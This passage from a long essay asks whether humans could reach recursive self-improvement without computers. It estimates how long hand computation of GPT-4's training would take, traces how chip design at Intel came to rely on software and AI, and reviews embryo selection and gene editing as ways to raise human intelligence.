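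Hall replies that people can get around some of their limits. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians can represent one, predict its properties and get better at doing so with practice. His main argument, like Chiang's, is about communities. A scientist may become set in one way of thinking, but the scientific community can try many until one fits. He suggests that the average person may be just below universality and the community above it.

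The fact that science has no visible limit is only weak evidence that none exists, because people might find it hard to notice a limit on their own understanding. Hall also concludes that people could in theory learn anything that a more capable machine discovers, but that doesn't follow from his argument about the community, because a community may collectively know something that no member can grasp as a whole. The comparison with chimpanzees has a weakness too. People can write down rules and follow them correctly without understanding the result, as Blanch's workers did, so by following rules they may still reach an idea too large for any human mind.

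### Training GPT-4 by hand

The "never in practice" reading depends on how much calculation a useful program needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. An operation here is roughly one addition or multiplication. Suppose that all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second and never rested:

2 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ (8 × 10⁹ operations a second) = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ seconds

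2.5 × 10¹⁵ seconds ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds a year) ≈ 79 million years

OpenAI's computers trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), about 300 million times as fast as all of humanity would by hand. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre could have done 23 such training runs a month. Later models need more computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take humanity about 1.8 billion years.

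One operation a second is also very optimistic. Multiplying two three-digit numbers might reasonably take a person 30 seconds. If every operation took that long and people worked eight hours a day, GPT-4 would take about 7 billion years, compared with the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

Even if all 450 people in the Tables Project had done one operation per second for eight full working years, they would have completed about 26 billion operations. The computers that trained GPT-4 did that many in about a hundred-millionth of a second.

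### Errors and coordination

This estimate doesn't account for human mistakes. If one operation in a million went wrong, there would be 2 × 10¹⁹ errors. Training can still work with small rounding errors, but a misplaced decimal point could spoil many later results. Having two people do every operation and compare answers would catch most mistakes, but would double the work.

People would also have to pass their results to each other. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson thought about this problem in detail after trying to calculate the weather by hand while he drove ambulances in France during the First World War. He used measurements from a morning in May 1910 to work out how pressure and wind would change at two points over six hours. NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages* notes that a six-hour forecast is not much use if it takes weeks to produce. Richardson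 wrote that the work took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, calculates from Richardson's other figures that this meant about 960 hours, probably spread over two years.

In 1922 Richardson imagined 64,000 clerks computing weather forecasts by hand in a hall like a theatre, with a map of the world on its walls. Lynch reproduces his description in *An Artist's Impression of Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory*. Each clerk would work on one equation, or part of one, for one region, and small illuminated signs would show the results to clerks in neighbouring regions. A director on a tall central pillar would shine a rosy light on regions that were running ahead and a blue light on those that had fallen behind.

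Richardson's estimate was too low. Lynch shows that covering the globe would take 6,400 pairs of grid squares with 32 people working on each pair, or 204,800 people. They would only keep pace with the weather. A useful forecast might require working five times as fast, which would take more than a million people.

Training a large network would be harder to coordinate than forecasting the weather. A region's weather over the next few hours depends mainly on neighbouring regions, but each update to a network's weights combines results from the whole network, and the next update can't start until the last one is complete. If training took 100,000 updates and the letters for each took a week to arrive, delivery alone would take about 1,900 years. Telegraphs and telephones would reduce the delay, but people would still have to copy down every number they received.

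### How much a cleverer method could save

The calculation also assumes that people would use OpenAI's method. To finish within a century, people doing one operation a second without rest would need a method about 790,000 times as efficient. If each operation took 30 seconds and they worked eight hours a day, they would need one about 71 million times as efficient.

Gains of this size are conceivable. In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024), the director of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 790,000-fold gain would take a little over 12 years. But the trend may not last that long, and researchers used computers to test the methods behind it. Humans working by hand would have to find the same improvements without computers.

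Sevilla also mentioned that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained a model equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost about $100,000. Some of the saving presumably came from cheaper chips, which wouldn't help anyone working by hand. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses chip speeds and prices to estimate training costs. At those speeds and prices, $700 buys something like 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Doing that many by hand would still take all of humanity about 1,200 years, and the resulting model would be far too weak to do AI research.

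The four-colour theorem shows both how much work a good method can save and how much it can leave. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Since there are infinitely many possible maps, nobody can check them one at a time. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite one by supposing that some maps do need five colours and considering the smallest of them:

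1. They drew up a list of 1,482 patterns and showed that the smallest map must contain at least one of them.
2. They showed that, whichever pattern it contained, replacing that pattern with something smaller would produce a smaller map that also needed five colours.
3. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

The computer did the checking in the second step. This took more than 1,000 hours and involved far more cases than any person could have processed, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues tried to read the proof, soon gave up and devised a simpler one with 633 patterns, which they describe in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994). A person could check the first step of their version in a few months, but the second still needs a computer.

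An organised society could probably have managed the 1976 calculation, though. Assuming the computer did a million operations a second, its 1,000 hours came to 3.6 trillion operations. Richardson's 64,000 clerks, doing one a second in ordinary working hours, would have finished in about eight years. GPT-4's training took more than five trillion times as many operations.

A better method can greatly reduce the work a proof requires. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, October 2026) proves a stronger result with more than 8,200 patterns. The proof had to cover over 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of neighbouring points, more than the number of operations in GPT-4's training. The researchers grouped similar arrangements, so one powerful computer could finish all the checks within a couple of hours. This reduced the work by vastly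 more than a factor of 790,000, but it was possible only because so many arrangements could share a single check. Nobody knows whether training a capable AI has a comparable shortcut. If it does, we could infer little from the 79 million years about what unaided humans could achieve.

Every correct proof of the theorem still relies on computers, and Inoue and colleagues also used them to find the patterns. Their program reported arrangements that contained no pattern on the list. They looked for new patterns to cover these and ran the program again, repeating the process until no such arrangements remained.

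### Designing a program without running it

Theorists without computers might be able to design a self-improving program on paper and leave someone else to run it. Turing designed his universal machine this way, and von Neumann his self-reproducing one. But they only had to prove that their machines could do something in principle. The designer of a learning program also needs to know whether it will learn anything useful in a reasonable time, which is much harder to prove.

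Testing the program may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of writing. Hall quotes Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty people could write an intelligent program in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At Turing's own rate of a thousand digits a day, that is roughly a billion digits. Turing preferred to write a much smaller program, which he called a child machine, and teach it the rest. A small group could write a short program by hand, but without running it they would have great difficulty telling which pages to discard.

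Theory can sometimes reveal a fault that would otherwise take years of work to discover. Richardson's forecast gave an absurd change in pressure because of imbalances in the starting data. His method was sound and is the basis of modern forecasting, according to ThatsMaths' *Richardson’s Fantastic Forecast Factory* (2016). But a theorist had found a serious problem with this kind of forecast before Richardson began his calculation. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson’s Forecast*, notes that Max Margules showed in 1904 that any attempt to predict pressure changes from the continuity equation, which expresses the conservation of mass, would fail.

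Machine learning has relied much more on experiment. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 per cent went on the final training of models it released. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies were 12 and 23 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, models that the companies never released and other research. Because these are shares of spending and chips stand idle more often during experiments, final training probably took a larger share of the operations. Even so, people working by hand would have to do much of the other work too, or find a way to do without it.

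Researchers working by hand could do small experiments. Richardson gave his imaginary hall a research department, which would test improvements on a small scale before anyone changed the main routine. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so a network with 100 weights needs about 600,000 operations to learn from 1,000 examples once. At 30 seconds an operation, the staff of the Tables Project could have done that in about 11 hours. Researchers could therefore have discovered by hand that neural networks learn, and could have compared simple ways of training them.

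Small networks can't show whether a large one will write working code or improve its own training. Even with a computer, Lenat spent years watching Eurisko's rules fail before he found a way to represent them that allowed useful changes. Theorists without a computer might write a program capable of recursive self-improvement, but they probably couldn't distinguish it from the many similar programs that stop improving.

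## Computer chips, designed with the computers they replace

Engineers have used computers to help design new computers since the late 1950s. Chip design is therefore the best historical test of the idea that humans can reach recursive self-improvement, but only by building computers first. Decades of figures also show how fast this improvement loop has run.

### Drawing a processor in coloured pencil

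Intel's 4004, announced in 1971, put a whole computer processor on one chip. It had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor's circuits. *History of 4004* (Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, 1996) describes how people designed nearly all of it by hand.

Federico Faggin worked out most of the circuits with a slide rule and graphs of how real transistors behaved. Three draftsmen then drew the layout, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, in coloured pencil on plastic film at 500 times actual size. Workers laid red film over the drawing, cut and peeled a stencil for each of the six layers, and shrank the stencils photographically. The first working 4004s came off the production line in January 1971, about nine months after Faggin joined Intel.

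Intel had access to a mainframe that could simulate critical circuits, but discouraged Faggin from using it because of the cost. By 1966, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, IBM engineers were already drawing circuits on screens, and software was checking the drawings and turning them into patterns for manufacture. So the 4004 shows that people could design a small processor with almost no help from computers, though other companies in the industry already used them.

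Larger chips soon took too long to draw. Lattin, who worked at Intel, reported in *VLSI Design Methodology* (1979) that a layout designer completed only five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections, even with an interactive drawing system. At that rate, a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug. Lattin thought a project of that size would be almost impossible to manage. He expected such chips by 1982, the year Intel introduced the 80286, which had 134,000 transistors.

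The size of the drawings would eventually have become a problem too. The 4004's lines were 10 micrometres wide on the chip and 5 millimetres wide on a drawing of about 1.5 by 2 metres. By 2010, according to Intel, the smallest circuit features on its chips were 32 nanometres across. A drawing that showed those features 5 millimetres wide would measure about 470 by 625 metres, even for a chip no bigger than the 4004.

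Chip layouts outgrew paper in the 1970s, when draftsmen began storing them in computers, but people still decided where everything went. They laid out every part of the 8086 (29,000 transistors, 1978) themselves, but not every part of the 386 (275,000 transistors, 1985). Laying out an entire processor by hand therefore became impractical at somewhere around 100,000 transistors, though there is no exact threshold.

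### The steps that software took over

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, a trend now known as Moore's law. He worried that designers might not keep up. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, explain how they did. Whenever a task became too painful with the old methods, engineers wrote or borrowed software for it:

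| Processor | Year | Transistors | Main new job for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | Very little |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | Storing and checking layouts |
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | Simulating the logic before anyone drew the circuits |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Placing and wiring the control logic |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Turning a written description of the control logic into a layout |
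| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | Proving that hand-designed circuits matched their description |

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors.

Engineers began simulating chips early because it is much cheaper to find a mistake before making the chip. Intel's first simulator calculated how the voltages in a circuit changed over time and could handle at most a few hundred transistors. For the 80286, engineers wrote a program that calculated only the final value of each signal, 0 or 1, at the end of each clock phase. It ran fast enough to simulate far more of the chip. Other engineers checked that the real circuits would settle in time.

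Placement software for the 386 used simulated annealing, a method of searching by trial and error. The program started with some arrangement of small ready-made circuits, called cells, and estimated the total length of wire needed to connect them. It then tried moving or swapping cells. It kept every change that shortened the wires, and it kept a change that lengthened them by an amount *d* with probability

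e^(−d/T)

The "temperature" *T* starts high and falls gradually. If *d* is 2, the program accepts the change 61 per cent of the time when *T* is 4, but only 2 per cent when *T* is 0.5. The earlier delivery program got stuck at 212 kilometres because it accepted only shorter routes. Accepting some worse arrangements early helps to avoid this. Another program then ran the wires between rows of cells.

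The engineers had to change how they designed chips before any of this could work. In the 1970s they saved space with clever circuits that didn't correspond to any standard part, and an attempt to simulate the 8086 with standard parts failed. The 386 used a manufacturing technology that made such tricks less worthwhile, so its designers could build the control logic from a library of standard cells. Similarly, Lenat's Eurisko had written useful heuristics only after he broke them into small, regular pieces.

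Engineers used a special language to describe what the 486's control logic should do. Software simplified the logic, chose cells to carry it out, then placed and wired them. People still laid out the parts that needed the greatest speed and density. The 486 team had about 100 people, compared with the half dozen or so who designed the 4004's circuits and drew its layout. The number of transistors per person rose roughly thirtyfold in 18 years, though the two headcounts may not include the same jobs.

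The Pentium is an example of recursion in the strict sense, because an improvement to one design step had made it easier to improve another. Its engineers needed to confirm that the circuits they had designed by hand did what the written description required. They converted the circuits and the description into logical formulas, then compared the formulas using the software that had simplified the 486's logic.

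Checking the description itself was harder. In 1994 a mathematician found that the Pentium sometimes got divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions. A clerk checking one division a minute without rest would need about 17,000 years to check nine billion. Gelsinger and colleagues report that simulations of this kind still take more than 80 per cent of the computing power Intel uses for design.

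### Naam's argument from Intel

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that Intel was already a self-improving superintelligence. Its teams of people and computers could design things that no individual could. Its faster chips led to faster computers, which helped it design the next chips by running better simulations and taking over more of the work. Yet this had not led to runaway growth. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's observation that the percentage growth of large technology companies, including Intel, tends to slow as they get bigger.

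The loop was less direct at first than Naam suggests. The 386 team ran its software on an IBM mainframe. Intel moved to workstations only late in the 486 project, and its engineers were eager to design the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines.

A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) objects that the combined intelligence of Intel's people and processors is growing exponentially. That is a fair criticism of using revenue to measure a company's abilities. But exponential growth isn't an explosion unless the doubling time shrinks, and the doubling time for Intel's transistor counts rose from about 2.1 years between 1971 and 1993 to about 2.3 years between 1993 and 2010.

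Even this steady pace required more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes one eighteenth as much to that growth. That is a fall of about 6.8 per cent a year, the figure The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports for the semiconductor industry. Bloom and colleagues derive the number of researchers from companies' research spending and the wages of skilled workers, so their count also reflects money spent on computers and software.

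Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier version that gave a figure of 25 times, questions the word "harder". By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Doubling that density adds far more transistors than the first doubling did, so the need for more people is hardly surprising. The objection is reasonable as a point about how much researchers achieve, but an explosion depends on percentage growth. Better computers did not help enough to offset whatever was making the next doubling harder.

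Moore's law depends on manufacturing as well as design, and the two did not improve at the same rate. *Designing for Success* (Spirakis, 1999) cites an industry finding that chips were growing in complexity more than twice as fast as companies' ability to build them, even though Intel already used over 100 software tools to design, validate and test a microprocessor.

In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam adds that the difficulty of some problems grows too quickly for faster computers to help much. Finding the best possible placement for a chip's cells is one such problem. But this difficulty limits perfect solutions much more than useful ones. The 386's designers needed only a good placement, and they found one using simulated annealing.

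Vinding extends the argument to AI that designs AI. He doubts that human programmers are the main bottleneck. He expects that even if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them. Intel, too, was only a tiny part of the world economy it depended on, so Vinding thinks the question is whether the economy can grow explosively.

Intel's history is good evidence that a self-improving system with superhuman parts need not accelerate. It is weaker evidence about a system in which machines do all the work, because engineers still wrote the description of each processor, and a faster chip did not give them better ideas. Yudkowsky made the same point about Engelbart's tools. But Vinding's other bottlenecks would remain even if machines replaced the engineers.

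### AI as a chip designer

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that AI could do one of the jobs people still did in chip design, deciding where a chip's large blocks of memory should go. Their neural network places the blocks one at a time, and other software arranges the small cells around them. The network improves through reinforcement learning, with a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires.

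The researchers said the network took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google used the method for its TPUs, the chips it trains neural networks on, so a neural network was helping to design the hardware for later networks.

Other specialists disputed the results. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used for the 386, often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied that the group had not first trained the network on other chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand. Google's continued use of the method suggests it is useful, but outsiders can't repeat the main comparison because the TPU designs are private.

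AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one calculation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. This is recursive, since Gemini helped to speed up the training of its successors, but DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months.

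AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and adopted the change. But DeepMind acknowledged that the ordinary design software used later in the process also found this improvement, so AlphaEvolve's change may not have made the finished chip any better.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design much more fully with AI. They hope that faster design will let chips and AI models improve each other in quick succession. When the company launched in December 2025, it had no chip of its own, and its evidence that the plan could work was the founders' work at Google.

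Manufacturing would still limit the pace. If a chip takes 24 months to design and 8 to make and test, cutting the design to one month makes the whole cycle only about 3.6 times as fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this loop from one in which AI improves only software, without any delay for manufacturing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that how long each loop takes is important and that earlier models neglected it.

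### Was there another way?

Modern AI depends on earlier computers. The Intel 4004, a chip that people could draw in pencil, ran about 100,000 instructions a second. Even if each instruction had counted as a full operation, training GPT-4 in 100 days would have taken about 23 trillion 4004s. Making that many was never a realistic substitute for making better chips, and engineers used computers to design the better ones.

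This history shows how people designed chips, but not that they had no other way to do it. The Mathematical Tables Project had enough staff to put in Lattin's 120 person-years in a few months, if anyone could have divided up the job. Lattin also proposed that designers build processors from repeated structures and draw each structure once, which did not depend on software making the design decisions. The 8086's designers had individually drawn only 6,600 of its 29,000 transistors. He thought that more regular designs could cut the work of laying out a 100,000-transistor chip from 60 person-years to 5.

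AI chips are unusually well suited to design by hand, because neural networks repeat the same simple arithmetic. Google's first TPU had 65,536 identical units for multiplying and adding. People might have drawn one unit by hand and copied it photographically. They would still have had to design the control circuits, check the whole chip and make features far too small to cut from film. Nobody has tried to do all this without computers, and companies had no reason to, since computers were cheaper.

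A chip designed without automation would still be part of a computer, so it would show only that people could do without automated design. To avoid computers altogether, people would have to improve their own minds instead, and chip design provides no evidence about whether they could.

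## Raising human intelligence by biology

Better tools have barely changed the human brain, so people who wanted to improve themselves without machines would have to change the brain too. The main biological way to do this is to influence which genes children are born with. If children made more intelligent this way grew up to find better ways of raising intelligence, the process would be recursive in the strict sense.

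A participant in *SRG 4*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, restated Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, an ultraintelligent person would be the best at improving people, so each generation could improve the next. One reply was that even someone far more intelligent than von Neumann wouldn't have time to master every field. Another used the example of an ultraintelligent wasp, which surpasses all other wasps at everything they do but still can't build a simple computing machine. The wasp example is the more serious objection, because the most intelligent member of a species may not be intelligent enough to produce a more intelligent successor.

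### Choosing between embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait that many genes influence. The score counts the genetic variants linked to the trait and weights each one by the strength of its link in a large study of other people (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, 2019).

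Sibling embryos inherit different random halves of each parent's genes, so their scores differ. But the variance of the scores, which is the square of the standard deviation, is only half as large among siblings as in the general population. The expected gain from choosing the top embryo instead of an average one is:

gain = selection intensity × standard deviation of the score among siblings

The selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group typically exceeds the group's average. For ten embryos it is 1.54. Karavani and colleagues used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ in a group of young Greek men. With IQ's standard deviation of 15 points, the calculation is:

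standard deviation of the score in the population = 15 × √0.043 ≈ 3.1 points

standard deviation among siblings = 3.1 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.2 points

gain = 1.54 × 2.2 ≈ 3.4 points

When the researchers simulated embryos from the men's DNA, the average gain was about 3 points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, had estimated much higher gains, 11.5 points for the best of 10 embryos and 18.8 for the best of 100. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which would require a score that explained half the variance in IQ. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their estimates, calls the assumption conservative because the standard deviation among siblings is usually 7 to 11 points. But that spread includes every cause of differences between siblings, and the formula should use only the part that a score can predict.

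The table applies the formula to both assumptions:

| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain if the standard deviation is 7.5 | Gain if it is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

The gain grows slowly because each extra embryo is less likely than the one before to be the best so far. The eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than the first ten, while the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all the others, and when it does, the margin is usually smaller. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, so the top rows of the table apply to most parents.

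### What parents could expect

Even these gains assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, accounts for the losses before birth. Some embryos are abnormal, don't survive freezing or fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. Choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 should have added about 3 IQ points. With the losses included, Branwen estimated that the gains would have been 0.39 and 0.68 points in two groups of patients.

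Scores have improved since then, but researchers disagree about how much more they can improve. Branwen put the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos at 9 IQ points, assuming that common variants explain about a third of the variance in IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a maximum of about 6 points, using a figure of 14 per cent from comparisons within families.

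The source of the figure matters because a score can reflect family circumstances as well as genetic effects. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that some early studies picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families. Such genes help predict differences between strangers but are useless for choosing between siblings, who share a home. Companies that sell embryo selection therefore need to show that their scores predict differences between siblings.

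The developers of one commercial score report an association of about 0.45 between their score and general ability among siblings, after correcting for the inaccuracy of short intelligence tests. If siblings' abilities have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, the differences predicted by the score have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, and the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 points. This is higher than the supposed maximum of 6, though the correction may explain part of the discrepancy. The developers haven't fully disclosed how they built the score, but they report similar results from one based on public data.

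Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it to choose embryos, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still describes the practice as experimental, and most of the evidence comes from models rather than children.

An average gain also guarantees little for any one child. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explained 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, about three times as much as the scores of the time. A child chosen from ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below average. The researchers also studied families with about ten adult children each. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not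 the tallest.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Selection would be much more powerful if embryos could become parents without growing up. Shulman first described this idea, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. It has four steps:

1. Choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make more embryos.
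4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add as many as 130 IQ points. A gain that large would be as hard to interpret as Chiang's IQ of 300. Selecting with the 2019 score would add 3.4 points per round, or about 34 over ten rounds.

The score would also become less reliable with each round. Researchers derive it from people within the normal range, and selection would soon move far outside that range. Selection would also favour variants whose benefits the original study had overestimated by chance, much as Eurisko favoured heuristics with inflated scores. Researchers couldn't test the intelligence of embryos, so they could first check the score's predictions years after a birth.

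*From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) describes a maize experiment, begun in the late nineteenth century, in which breeders have selected for high oil content for more than 100 generations and are still making progress. Genetic variety can evidently last a very long time under selection, which is some reason for optimism. But the breeders could measure the oil in real plants every generation, and the laboratory method would skip that step.

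The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have made mouse eggs and sperm this way. Cattle breeders are also interested in the method because, according to *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle*, pregnancy and puberty make each generation take years even when breeders select animals by their DNA.

In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and made the eggs discard half the chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs they produced developed for five or six days after fertilisation, but with abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also used up a donated egg, so this method wouldn't supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs.

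The reference article *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. A first birth would still be far from ten reliable rounds of selection in a row. The article also reports surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though people were similarly wary of IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

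### Editing the genes directly

Gene editing could add useful variants that neither parent has, and its gains wouldn't depend on the number of embryos. But each variant has very little effect. Suppose that 10,000 equally important variants explain half of the variance in IQ, and that each is present in half of all gene copies. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take 100 edits.

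Researchers would also have to know which variants to change. A score can work using a harmless variant that people usually inherit with the one that matters, but editing the harmless variant would achieve nothing. Every edit also risks damaging other DNA.

Medicine still mostly makes single genetic changes. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a therapy designed to correct one faulty variant in his liver cells. At least two American start-ups announced plans that year to study embryo editing, saying they aimed to prevent disease. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes a representative of Herasight, which sells embryo selection, as saying that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight has a commercial reason to prefer selection, but the technical problems support the prediction.

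### Which steps need a computer?

The arithmetic behind a polygenic score is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The polygenic score for IQ that Karavani and colleagues tested came from a study of 234,569 people. If researchers had measured a million variants in each person, one addition per variant would come to about 230 billion additions. Richardson's 64,000 clerks, each doing one addition a second during working hours, could finish in about six months. A real study needs many times more work, for example to account for ancestry and for variants that people inherit together.

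Reading the DNA is much harder without computers. In the 1970s researchers read it by eye from marks on film, a few hundred letters at a time. At one reading per variant, the same study would need more than 200 billion readings. Embryo selection by polygenic score, repeated selection and gene editing for intelligence all depend on such data.

Selective breeding doesn't need computers, because breeders can measure adults' intelligence with written tests and do the calculations by hand. If only people with IQ scores in the top 10% had children in each generation, these parents would score about 26 points above the mean on average. If half of that advantage passed to their children through their genes, the average would rise by 13 points. Ten generations, at 20 to 30 years each, would take about 250 years and add 130 points if the gains didn't diminish.

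Selectively breeding people would also be monstrous, because someone would have to prevent nine people in ten from having children, generation after generation, and treat the rest as breeding stock. Governments in the twentieth century forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in the name of eugenics, and Nazi Germany also murdered people it considered unfit. Choosing embryos doesn't involve such force, but it raises other moral problems. *Is there a valid ethical objection to the clinical use*, a review of the debate over laboratory-made eggs and sperm, lists fears that people would treat embryos as raw material, that inequality would grow, and that children would lose their right to an open future.

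People have also raised test scores without choosing anyone's genes. According to *SRG 4*, IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Suggested causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. Over 30 years this would add about 9 points, more than the newest genetic score predicts from choosing among ten embryos. But such gains may be ending, and they come partly from removing harms such as lead in petrol, which a country can do only once.

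### One human generation against thousands of rounds

A program working at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of about one round every four hours could complete about 50,000 rounds in a human generation of 25 years. Even a laboratory that took six months to build each new model would build 50 in that time.

Repeated embryo selection wouldn't close this gap. Ten rounds might take five years, but the children would then need another 20 to 25 years before they could do research. All ten rounds would use the same methods, and the process becomes recursive only when the children grow up and improve those methods. The ten rounds would therefore amount to one recursive step in 25 to 30 years. Researchers could test the children's intelligence earlier, but they couldn't tell from a ten-year-old's score whether she would be good at genetics.

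*The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) gives further reasons why software can change itself faster. Someone improving a brain must find a way to physically make each change, whereas a program only has to rewrite its own code. People might also refuse rapid changes to their brains for fear of no longer being the same person. Finally, a program can restore an earlier version after a bad change, but a child can't be restored this way, and it would be wrong for parents and doctors to treat her as a discarded version.

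### Vinge's easier road

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" that amplifying human intelligence might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because it builds on minds that already work and doesn't require understanding intelligence well enough to create it in a machine. He included biological improvement among the possible methods, but most of his proposals combined people with computers, such as human-computer chess teams. His argument therefore only indirectly supports the idea that unaided humans could improve themselves.

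Vinge's reasoning has another weakness. A working brain is a good starting point only if people can change it, and the brain didn't evolve to be easy to edit, just as Lenat didn't design his first heuristics to be easy to edit. Deep learning also avoided the difficulty Vinge saw in AI, because engineers can train a capable network without understanding intelligence.

Bostrom doubts that connecting brains directly to computers would help much. *SRG 4* summarises his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, eyes and hands are already very good at exchanging information, and other parts of the brain probably limit thinking. Vinge himself worried that amplifying individuals' intelligence could produce a sinister elite, since evolution has made people competitive.

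### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Some AI-risk researchers now support human enhancement as a safety measure. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international halt to developing superintelligence and suggested using the time to make people more intelligent. They think that making superintelligence safe is too hard for today's researchers and that a failure might leave no second chance. Enhanced humans would be more likely to solve the problem, and they would probably still share most human motives.

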